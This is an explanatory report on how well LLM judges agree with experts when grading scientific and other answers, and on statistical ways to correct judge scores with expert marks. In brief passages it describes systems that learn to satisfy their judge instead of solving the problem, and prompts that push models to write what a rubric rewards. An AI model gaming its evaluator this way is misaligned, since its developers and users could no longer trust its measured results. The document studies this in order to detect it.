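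The sample also had few clearly bad designs. In the subset used to check extreme scores, both judges gave full marks to 21 designs, and the experts nearly always agreed. But no design got a 0 from both judges, so the study can't show whether they would recognize a useless experiment.

The simulation allows a check without experts because the correct mechanism is known. Across ten models, the judges' scores for experiment design correlated at 0.92 with how often each model found the mechanism, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.00. This suggests that the scores reflect something real, although stronger models may write better explanations as well as choose better experiments.

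The scores can also rise without any clear improvement in the results. When the researchers told nine models to work through the four steps explicitly, the judges gave all nine higher scores for prediction. The models' success rates changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and every interval included zero. The prompt may have led the models to write what earns points under the rubric.

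### A right verdict with a wrong explanation

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) checked explanations as well as verdicts. They collected 32 short programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids, and made a faulty copy of each by adding small defects, such as a reversed sign, that did not stop the program from running. AI agents had to decide whether each program was physically valid, first by reading the code and then by running tests.

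Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. Even with its reasoning mode on, 31 per cent of its correct "invalid" verdicts missed every real defect, and 21 per cent came with a false claim about the code. In one case with the reasoning mode off, it saw the simulation break down and blamed the calculation of a shock wave's speed. That calculation was the same as in the working version, and the real fault was a reversed sign elsewhere. This would have counted as a success if only verdicts were scored.

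Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer model, identified at least one real defect every time and made false claims in only 3 to 5 per cent of cases. Not all models therefore have the problem, but verdicts alone would not have shown which model did.

These percentages come from another LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a human expert audited 20 of its assessments. The expert and the judge agreed in 18 cases on whether the explanation found none, some or all of the defects, in 19 on whether it found at least one, and in 18 on whether it made a false claim. With so few cases, agreement on 18 out of 20 has a 95 per cent interval from 70 to 97 per cent.

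Only half of the audit tested whether the judge could spot a bad explanation, because the expert found none among the ten from Gemini 3.7. The judge agreed that all ten named a real defect and made no false claims. Among the ten from Gemini 2.5, the expert found false claims in four. The judge caught all four but also objected to two others, so it may slightly exaggerate how often Gemini 2.5 went wrong.

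The judge also had the working program next to the faulty one, so it could find the defect by comparing them, which is much easier than finding it in the faulty program alone. Its good result is weak evidence of how well it would assess an explanation without a correct one to compare it with.

### Answers damaged on purpose

D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025), in *YESciEval*, test judges without any expert marks, by damaging answers and seeing whether the scores fall. Four language models answered 421 research questions by summarizing the abstracts of relevant papers. The same models then judged the answers on nine qualities, each scored from 1 to 5. Every quality has its own subtle and extreme kinds of damage, such as these:

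| Quality | Subtle damage | Extreme damage |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Add a sentence from a related answer | Add sports news |
| Completeness | Remove the last sentence | Remove it and add unrelated text |
| Cohesion | Swap the last two sentences | Shuffle all the sentences |
| Integration | Remove the first linking word or phrase | Remove all of them |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest judge, scored answers far too high. It gave scores above 4 for correctness even to extremely damaged answers. One such answer, about nitrogen in the Pacific Ocean, ended with the result of an Olympic basketball final.

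D'Souza and colleagues first fine-tuned this judge on the four models' assessments of undamaged answers, which made it even more generous. They then used reinforcement learning with pairs of good and bad assessments. In a good assessment, an extremely damaged answer scored 1 and a subtly damaged one scored at most 3. Training only on damaged answers made the judge too harsh. After training on a mix of damaged and undamaged answers, it gave high scores to undamaged answers, about 3 to subtly damaged ones and about 1 to extremely damaged ones.

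The result shows that training can stop a judge from accepting nearly everything. It is weak evidence of scientific judgment, because the test answers were damaged in the same ways as the training answers, and the judge may have learned to spot that damage. None of the listed kinds of damage puts a specific error into a scientific argument. The researchers also chose the target scores themselves, and an expert might not agree that an answer with one stray sentence deserves a 3 for correctness, since that sentence may be true.

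Simple tests can reveal faults even in a judge that agrees well with people. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Llama 2 70B, used as a judge, agreed relatively well with people on real answers but misjudged many dummy answers. The dummy answers included replies such as "Yes" and "Sure", which were unrelated to the question.

### Tests that can tell the explanations apart

To find out why a judge agrees with experts, a developer can change one feature of an answer at a time. A sound answer to the black hole question might start from general relativity, in which the horizon lies where 1 − 2GM/(rc²) equals zero. The developer could change that expression to 1 − GM/(rc²) but leave the conclusion, r = 2GM/c², unchanged. The conclusion would still be true but would no longer follow from the expression. The table shows how three kinds of judge should respond to this test and two others.

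| Test | Judge that compares conclusions | Judge that responds to wording | Judge that follows the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break one step, keep the conclusion | Score stays the same | Score stays about the same | Score falls |
| Reword the answer, keep the content | Score stays the same | Score changes | Score stays the same |
| Ask where the error is | Can't find it if the conclusion is right | Picks a step that sounds doubtful | Names the broken step |

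Real judges probably mix these methods, so the size and frequency of the changes matter. The developer should compare each altered answer with its own original to remove the effects of any general leniency in the judge and any difference in difficulty between questions.

Berman and colleagues used this kind of comparison on their pairs of programs. When Gemini 2.5, with its reasoning mode on, only read the code, it gave the faulty program a higher validity score than the working one in 15 per cent of pairs. Running tests reduced this to 6 per cent. Gemini 3.7 almost never made the mistake, even when it only read the code.

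They also tested rewording by changing the comments and variable names but not what the programs did. When the comments were misleading, Gemini 2.5 with its reasoning mode off accepted only 25 per cent of the working programs, even after running them. Gemini 3.7 was much less sensitive to these changes.

A judge asked to find an error may name one even when there is none, so a high detection rate means little unless the test also measures false alarms on sound answers. In another of Berman and colleagues' experiments, eight open models compared a program with its equations, a description and its numerical output. When all four matched, the models reported a mismatch 47 per cent of the time.

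These tests still need experts, but the experts' task is smaller. They have to confirm that the broken step is wrong and that the reworded answer means the same as the original. The errors should also resemble those that systems make. A judge that finds every reversed sign may still overlook a missing assumption, because the omission leaves no wrong line to find.

### When a judge doesn't need to reason like an expert

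To rank systems, a judge only needs scores that rise and fall with the quality of their answers. It can produce such scores by reading only the conclusions, if every system's correct conclusions rest on sound reasoning about equally often. Its scores will then be shifted by a similar amount for every system, which mostly preserves their order.

A judge that checks only results can rank two systems differently from experts who read the derivations if one system reaches more of its correct results through bad reasoning. Suppose system A gets 70 of 100 results right, 66 of them with sound reasoning, and system B gets 73 right, 58 of them with sound reasoning. The judge ranks B higher, while the experts rank A higher.

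Luong and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen in practice. Besides the proofs, they set 400 problems with short answers and used a judge that checked only the final answers. The judge agreed with human markers on 98.9 per cent of 800 answers. The table compares its scores for five models with the experts' scores for the same models' proofs on the basic problems.

| Model | Short answers correct (judge) | Score for basic proofs (experts) |
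|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% |

Six of the ten pairs of models are in the opposite order in the two columns, perhaps partly because the problems were different. Over the full set of models, the order was broadly similar, with Claude Opus 4 last in both tests and the leading version of Gemini Deep Think first. Judging results can therefore be enough to separate weak systems from strong ones, but it may mislead when the systems are close and the quality of their reasoning matters.

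A judge that assesses results but not reasoning is enough for decisions about single answers only if the user needs just the result. A physicist who wants to extend a derivation also needs the steps to be right.

The risk is greater when a system can adapt to its judge, since it may find ways to earn marks without solving the problem. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) studies systems that solve olympiad problems. Experts marked one full run for each of two Gemini models without knowing which system had produced the proofs, and their scores were close to the automatic ones. The study recommends treating any gap between expert and automatic scores as a possible sign that a system has learned to satisfy the judge instead of proving the result.

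## Does the agreement hold for new systems and other fields?

A validation study shows how well one version of a judge agreed with certain experts about certain systems' answers to certain questions. Agreement may be lower for a stronger system, in another field, or after an update to the judge. Studies of such changes have found results ranging from almost no loss of agreement to a collapse, so developers can't assume that an old result still applies.

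### Better systems make subtler errors

Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and catches 90 per cent of crude errors, such as a wrong formula. It catches only 30 per cent of subtle ones, such as an approximation used outside its valid range. An old system and a new one each answer 1,000 questions.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 (360 crude, 40 subtle) | 100 (20 crude, 80 subtle) |
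| Wrong answers the judge catches | 336 (84%) | 42 (42%) |
| Agreement with a perfect expert | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Percentage agreement rises slightly, even though the judge now misses more than half of the wrong answers.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges handle answers from newer models. They fine-tuned judges on answers from weaker models, which had solved 17 to 26 per cent of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. They then tested the judges on answers from stronger models, which had solved 42 to 50 per cent. Each test paired a correct answer with a wrong one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one.

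Every judge did worse on the stronger models' answers. Retraining on answers from strong models raised accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 percentage points. Any extra difficulty in judging strong models' answers can't fully explain the drop, because judges trained on those answers nearly always did worse on weak models' answers, which should have been easier if difficulty were the only cause.

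Nearly all the judges, which were small fine-tuned models, also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. The questions had known answers. A large general model with a short prompt has less opportunity to overfit, so its performance may drop less.

### Judges that favour similar models

A judge may give higher scores to models like itself, as GPT-4V did when it ranked itself above Claude on university exams. A validation that includes no systems from the judge's own family cannot reveal this bias.

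Measuring the bias is difficult because a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with four families of open models. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, but never judged answers it had written itself. The table shows how often each family won, with ties counted as half a win.

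| Family | Wins with its own family's judge | Wins with the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.3 |

Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same family shows that the Yi and Qwen judges were equally biased towards their own families. The Yi judge's bias doesn't show in its verdicts alone, since it gave its own family 49.7 per cent and the others an average of 50.1 per cent, but the other judges rated Yi's answers clearly worse. The Qwen judge gave its own family 62.0 per cent and the others 46.0 per cent, but about half of that gap came from Qwen's better answers.

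The average advantage was 6.7 points, and it did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human preferences on a subset of the answers. Much of it may come from familiarity, because judges found text from their own model family easier to predict. The models date from 2024 and the prompts were general, so the size of the effect may differ for current judges that compare scientific answers with a reference.

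### When systems and judges adapt to each other

Developers also use judges inside their systems. A search system might use one to reorder the passages it retrieves, and a question-answering system might write several drafts and return the one its judge scores highest. Dietz (2026) argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that using judges this way starts a spiral.

Researchers first validate a judge on systems that don't contain one. The good result encourages developers to build similar judges into their systems. This improves the systems, but also moves their output towards whatever the judge rewards, including answers it wrongly scores highly. The old validation then overstates how well the judge agrees with people about the new systems, and developers may adopt a worse system because it scores higher.

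Choosing among drafts is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a system writes four equally good drafts and picks the one its own judge scores highest. If that judge's scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points for reasons unrelated to quality, the chosen draft will score about 5 points above average without being any better. An outside judge with the same biases will overrate it by the same amount.

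Dietz runs no new experiment and relies mainly on a simulation from *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, an earlier paper by Dietz and eight co-authors. The simulation used data from a 2024 search competition. The researchers took 60 systems that rank passages by relevance and reordered each system's results using labels from Umbrela, an LLM judge. They then scored the systems twice, once with Umbrela's labels and once with human labels. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the most relevant passages come first.

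Human labels confirmed that reordering improved the results. But Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking of the systems and the human ranking fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders rose from 8 to 18 per cent. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the judge's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

This is an extreme case, because every system used the same labels that later determined its score. Reordering also narrowed the range of human scores from roughly 0.45–0.75 to 0.60–0.75, which would lower tau even without shared errors. The data contain one striking real example, a system with a built-in LLM evaluator that scored 0.81 with the judge and 0.63 with people.

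Dietz supports the rest of the argument by reasoning alone. The simulation does not show how often developers use judges similar enough to cause the problem, or whether it affects scientific question answering. Dietz also suggests, as a claim for others to test, that a judge has a "knowledge ceiling": once the best systems satisfy everything the judge can check, it can no longer tell them apart.

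Dietz recommends collecting fresh answers from current systems in every evaluation round and having people mark them. The judge should also be independent of the systems, and its rubric should consist of narrow checks based on human-written criteria that a model couldn't guess. Using several judges or varying the prompts is not enough, because developers can build the same methods into their systems. They can also train on published human marks, so each round needs new ones.

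### Updates to the judge

Companies sometimes change or withdraw a model without notice, so a judge can change even if the developer does nothing. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) describes a deliberate switch from GPT-5.4 nano to the larger GPT-5.4 mini, which had done better in checks against human marks. The switch lowered the measured results by amounts that varied greatly between the models tested, and an uneven drop like this can alter a ranking.

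A larger judge usually agrees better with experts, but not always. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used six Qwen2.5 models to score 1,600 summaries of news articles. The average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest judge to 0.55 for the largest, but it fell from 0.41 to 0.32 between the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Between the models with 7 and 14 billion, the average barely changed, while the correlation for fluency fell from 0.39 to 0.27.

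### Other fields and other markers

Healthcare offers the broadest recent comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026 and collected these results from those with suitable figures:

| Agreement with experts | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 13 | 66–96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

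Judges tended to do better on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics than on open-ended ones such as counselling. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.88 when judging the quality of medical images, but its correlation with experts was 0.48 for the safety of counselling responses. Small changes to a task can also lower agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts.

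The studies used different judges, rubrics and experts, so the ranges don't show how much the field itself affects agreement. The ranges may also be too favourable, since developers have little reason to publish results for a judge that failed validation.

The earlier study *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) shows how general users and specialists can differ. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their field, and GPT-4, the judge, did the same.

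| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay users | 80% | 80% |

The judge often preferred more detail, while experts worried that too much could confuse or alarm a patient. It also overlooked advice that experts considered harmful. The benefit of telling the judge to act as an expert is uncertain, because the gain of 4 percentage points is only one question out of 25.

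*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human marks on 20 datasets, together called JUDGE-BENCH. Spearman's rho between GPT-4o's scores and human scores was 0.82 for reasoning on school mathematics problems, 0.63 for English-to-German translations from 2020, and 0.22 for those from 2023. Newer translation systems may make subtler errors, but the texts and the human marking may also have changed. On medical safety, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.01. Many models answered these questions with explanations instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced invalid replies with random marks, so the result partly reflects a failure to follow instructions.

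On datasets with graded scores, the JUDGE-BENCH models agreed less with experts than with non-experts, as GPT-4 did in the dietetics and mental health study. Narayanan found the reverse for 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all scored. The largest judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts but only 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Yet the crowdworkers agreed well with one another. Their scores depended partly on which article a summary covered and hardly at all on which system had written it.

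Validating a judge against one group of people therefore doesn't show how well it agrees with another group. The members of a group can also agree closely without measuring what the developer cares about. The experts had seen each other's first scores before a second round, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

### Are newer judges more dependable?

Some of the weakest results come from LLM judges that are now several generations old. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* found, in a recent test on scientific formulas, that LLM judges agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other.

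The choice of judge also sometimes makes little difference. *BenGER* replaced its main judge, GPT-5.4 mini, with models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The new judges differed in strictness but preserved the ranking of 12 systems on German legal cases. Hwang and colleagues found that several judge models agreed with experts to a similar degree.

But judges that agree with each other may share errors. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to score answers about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with each other more than three human annotators did (alpha = 0.41 compared with 0.09). Yet each judge's scores correlated weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33.

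Unreliable human scores are part of the problem. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23 and a noise ceiling of about 0.48. The best judge may therefore be closer to the ceiling than 0.33 suggests, but the study gives little reason to trust any judge on this criterion.

### When to revalidate, and on what

The right check depends on what has changed.

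| Change | Check | New expert marks? |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model, prompt or scoring code | Run the new judge on stored answers that experts have already marked | Usually only a few |
| Stronger system, or one from the judge's family | Compare the judge with experts on the new system's answers | Yes |
| System trained with a judge, or using one to choose answers | Compare its gains with the judge and with experts | Yes |
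| New field or type of question | Test new questions with experts in that field | Yes |
| New findings or standards in the field | Update the reference answers and rubric, then recheck affected answers | For those answers |

Even if nothing obvious has changed, a regular check can catch gradual drift and unannounced model updates. Stored marks make the check easy to repeat, but a new judge may have seen published marks in training, so some marks should stay private.

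The new sample should include the strongest current systems, some pairs of similar quality, and every type of question in use. Two experts should mark some of the answers independently, so that the developer can estimate the noise ceiling.

The sample also needs enough bad answers. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, rechecked its judge when it added five newer models. For 102 of 105 answers, the judge matched the researchers' labels on whether the answer's description was faithful. But it had marked all 105 as faithful, including the three that were not, which gives a kappa of 0.

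Three errors are too few to show how often a judge misses them. A judge that catches half of all errors would miss all three one time in eight. At the same error rate, a random sample would need about 1,050 answers to include 30 wrong ones. Adding answers that are likely to be wrong, such as those on which systems contradict each other, would take less grading. Results on these answers should be reported separately because they don't represent ordinary use.

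Experts should also re-mark some old answers, mixed in with the new ones, without being told which are which. If agreement falls only on the new answers, the new systems or questions are the likely cause. If it falls on the old answers too, the experts' standards or the judge may have changed.

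## How can a small set of expert marks correct a judge's scores?

An inaccurate judge can still give a sound estimate of a system's accuracy if the developer knows how often the judge errs in each direction. Experts can measure this by marking a random sample of each system's answers. The developer then uses their marks to correct the judge's average, but not its marks on individual answers.

### Why a correlation is not enough

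Suppose a judge accepts 95 per cent of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70 per cent of wrong ones (its specificity). Three systems with true accuracies of 20, 50 and 80 per cent will score 43, 62.5 and 82 per cent on average. A far worse judge, with both rates at 60 per cent, would score them 44, 50 and 56 per cent. Both judges have a system-level correlation of 1, so a developer can't use the correlation alone to calculate the true accuracies from a judge's scores.

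An answer-level correlation doesn't solve the problem. On a system that is right half the time, the first judge's marks and those of a second judge with the two rates swapped both correlate with the experts' at 0.67. But the first judge scores the system at 62.5 per cent and the second at 37.5 per cent.

Percentage agreement sets only a loose limit on the error in a judge's scores. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a judge with 85 per cent agreement can score a system up to 15 points too high or too low, depending on which way its errors go. In the worst case, two systems must differ by more than 30 points to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly.

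### Correcting right-or-wrong marks

The judge accepts some answers because they are correct and others because it misses their errors. If θ is the system's true accuracy, the share of answers it accepts is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction comes from medical screening. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, uses it because the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease.

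If the first judge above accepts 80 per cent of a system's answers, the true accuracy is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77. Out of 1,000 answers, about 769 are correct, and the judge accepts 731 of them. It also accepts 69 of the 231 wrong answers, which brings the total accepted to 800.

The denominator, often called J, measures how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the measured rates.

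### Why each system needs its own marks

The corrected accuracy depends heavily on specificity, which can fall when a system makes subtler errors. The table shows how the true accuracy behind a judged score of 80 per cent varies with specificity when sensitivity is fixed at 0.95.

| Specificity | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 73% |
| 0.70 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 82% |

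A developer can use fewer expert marks by measuring the judge's error rates on one system and applying them to all. The corrected difference between systems A and B is then (p_A − p_B)/J. As long as J is positive, this has the same sign as the raw difference, so the correction makes the gap look bigger but can't fix a wrong ranking.

Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.70 for system A, which is 77 per cent accurate, and 0.50 for system B, which is 72 per cent accurate. The judge scores A at 80 per cent and B at 82.4 per cent. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens B's false lead from 2.4 to 3.7 points.

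Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
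| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

With shared error rates, the corrected result was further from the truth than the raw scores, yet its interval excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed that false confidence, but Gemma's J was so low that the interval was too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system and checking whether the values differ. But similar values don't guarantee that shared error rates will give a correct comparison. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still put Qwen clearly ahead when the two models were almost equally accurate.

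### Prediction-powered inference

Another method estimates the judge's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. Each expert mark equals the judge's mark plus the difference between them, and the same is true of the averages:

average expert mark = average judge mark + average (expert − judge) difference

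The developer estimates the first term on the right from a large set of judged answers and the second from a random sample that experts have also marked. The method doesn't require estimates of the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and it also works for graded scores.

Suppose the judge accepts 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. Experts and the judge both mark another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same source. The judge accepts 160 of them and the experts accept 150, so the experts' acceptance rate is 0.05 lower. Subtracting this difference from the judge's 0.80 on the 10,000 answers gives a corrected accuracy of 0.75.

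With N judged answers and n marked ones, the standard error is

SE = √[Var(judge)/N + Var(expert − judge)/n]

The second variance depends on how the judge's errors divide between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Suppose the judge wrongly accepted 20 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 10. The expert's mark minus the judge's is −1 for 20 answers, +1 for 10 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475. The standard error is √(0.16/10,000 + 0.1475/200) = 0.027, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 70 to 80 per cent. Having the judge score a million more answers would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 answers the experts marked.

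If the judge had wrongly accepted 10 answers and made no other errors, the average difference would still be −0.05, but the standard error would be only 0.016. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average but still make the correction less certain.

### Giving the judge the right weight

A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the expert marks alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

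estimate = ȳₙ + λ(x̄_N − x̄ₙ)

Here ȳₙ and x̄ₙ are the experts' and the judge's averages on the marked sample, and x̄_N is the judge's average on the large set. A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. When N is very large, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(y) − 2λ Cov(x, y) + λ² Var(x)] / n

The variance of the corrected score is smallest when λ = Cov(x, y)/Var(x), where it equals Var(y)(1 − ρ²)/n. Here ρ is the answer-level correlation between the judge's and the experts' marks on that system's answers. The mean of the expert marks alone has variance Var(y)/n, so adding the judge reduces the variance as much as having 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many expert marks.

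The next table applies each method to the example. On the 200 expert-marked answers, the judge's sensitivity is 140/150, its specificity is 30/50, and ρ is 0.58.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 80% | 0.4 | 79.2–80.8% |
| 200 expert marks alone | 75% | 3.1 | 69.0–81.0% |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 75% | 4.4 | 66.4–83.6% |
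| Prediction-powered, weight of 1 | 75% | 2.7 | 69.6–80.4% |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 75% | 2.5 | 70.1–79.9% |

The judge's uncorrected scores give by far the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the corrected estimate of 75 per cent. The sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise than using the expert marks alone, because it divides by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is only 0.53. With the best weight on the judge's scores, the 200 expert marks give an estimate as precise as nearly 300 would without the judge.

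Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples and an imperfect judge, the last three methods always rank in this order of precision for right-or-wrong marks. They also tested the methods on public votes from Chatbot Arena. The 90 per cent intervals from the best-weight method were 27 to 30 points wide, about a third as wide as those from the sensitivity and specificity correction. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone give intervals only about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have added little or nothing, which is plausible because J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

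The older correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, still has an advantage when the marked sample isn't representative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it remains valid if the sample contains too many wrong answers, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. If experts in the example deliberately marked 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the average difference would be about −0.17, and the basic prediction-powered estimate would fall to 63 per cent. The older correction would still give 75 per cent.

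A random sample does not guarantee an accurate estimate either. On Fiedler's biology questions, the best-weight method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval excluded the true difference. With a second judge, the estimate was 13.7 points. With such poor judges, the method relies mostly on the marked answers, so that sample may have favoured Gemma by chance.

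### How many marks is a judge worth?

The gain from a judge grows slowly at first and then steeply:

| Answer-level correlation | Value of each expert mark |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 marks |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |

Using a system-level correlation in this formula greatly overstates how much each expert mark is worth. Dinh and colleagues' correlation of 0.948 on whole exams would make each mark worth about ten, but the same judge's correlation of 0.701 on single questions makes it worth about two. The OpenAI judge's correlation of 0.994 in the cosmology study would make each mark worth more than eighty, though the real figure is unknown.

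The gain is smaller when the developer has few unmarked answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective number of marks as

n_eff = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

where N is now the total number of answers, including the marked ones. At a correlation of 0.7, 200 marks are worth about 390 if there are 10,000 answers in total, but only about 330 if there are 1,000.

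Comparing two systems requires a different correlation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, subtract one system's score from the other's on each question, once with human scores and once with automatic ones. The squared correlation between these two sets of differences is the share of human marks that the automatic score can save. At a correlation of 0.27, the within-question figure in Landesberg's study, the automatic score would save only about 7 per cent of the human marks.

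Gao and colleagues tested this on six sets of machine translations. The automatic scores that most reduced the number of human marks needed were often not the ones with the highest system-level correlations. They also found that having people mark different questions for each system, rather than the same ones, raised the variance of the human-only comparison by 16 to 181 per cent on average, depending on the data.

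### When the system is at least as good as the judge

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the system it marks can't save more than half of the expert marks. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The judge and the experts both mark answers right or wrong.
- The judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the system's answers, but on no larger a share than the system gets right.
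- The experts mark a random sample.
- The correction is unbiased and uses only the marks, not other information about the questions.

Under these conditions ρ² is at most 0.5, so each mark is worth at most two, however many answers the judge scores.

Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge also agrees with the experts on 90. The judge's ten errors can fall in different places:

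| The judge's ten errors | ρ² | Value of each expert mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all ten wrong answers | No correlation | 1.0 mark |
| Accepts five wrong answers, rejects five correct ones | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Rejects ten correct answers | 0.44 | 1.8 |

In the last row, the judge rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of correct ones. Half of the answers it rejects are therefore correct, as are all the answers it accepts. As the system's accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the value in this best case approaches two.

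The limit matters most for strong systems. GPT-6 Astra was right 98 per cent of the time on Chandra and colleagues' physics problems, so a judge of its answers would have to agree with experts more than 98 per cent of the time for the limit not to apply.

A judge can be more accurate than the system if marking is much easier than answering, as it often is with a good reference answer. If it makes half as many errors as the system, the limit rises to four. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger saving in expert marks. In the earlier example, the judge agreed with the experts on 85 per cent of answers from a system that was 75 per cent accurate, yet each expert mark was worth only 1.5 marks without the judge.

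Dorner and colleagues found that in practice, too, using a judge rarely reduced the number of marks needed by more than half. They used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, without giving them the correct answers. The reduction exceeded half only when the judges assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for that case. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the system's, so the same limit applies when newer judges assess newer systems.

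### Reporting corrected scores

An interval for a corrected score has to include the uncertainty in the correction as well as in the judge's average. For the sensitivity and specificity correction, Lee and colleagues use

SE = (1/J) √[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁]

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the marked sample. They make a small adjustment to the counts so that the interval works better with few marks. For six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, the resulting 95 per cent intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 per cent of random splits. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar systems.

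When Gao and colleagues calculated 95 per cent intervals using only uncorrected scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge, the intervals contained the true difference between translation systems only about 30 per cent of the time.

Even a judge that agrees closely with people needs correcting. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems and counted how often a standard test on the raw judge scores found a difference. The rate should have been 5 per cent, but for right-or-wrong marks it was about 37 per cent in one setting with a kappa of 0.81. For graded scores, false positives were most common at a weighted kappa between 0.80 and 0.90. This is likely because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so the test easily detects its remaining bias, which then looks like a real difference between the systems. The exact rates depend on the biases in the simulation.

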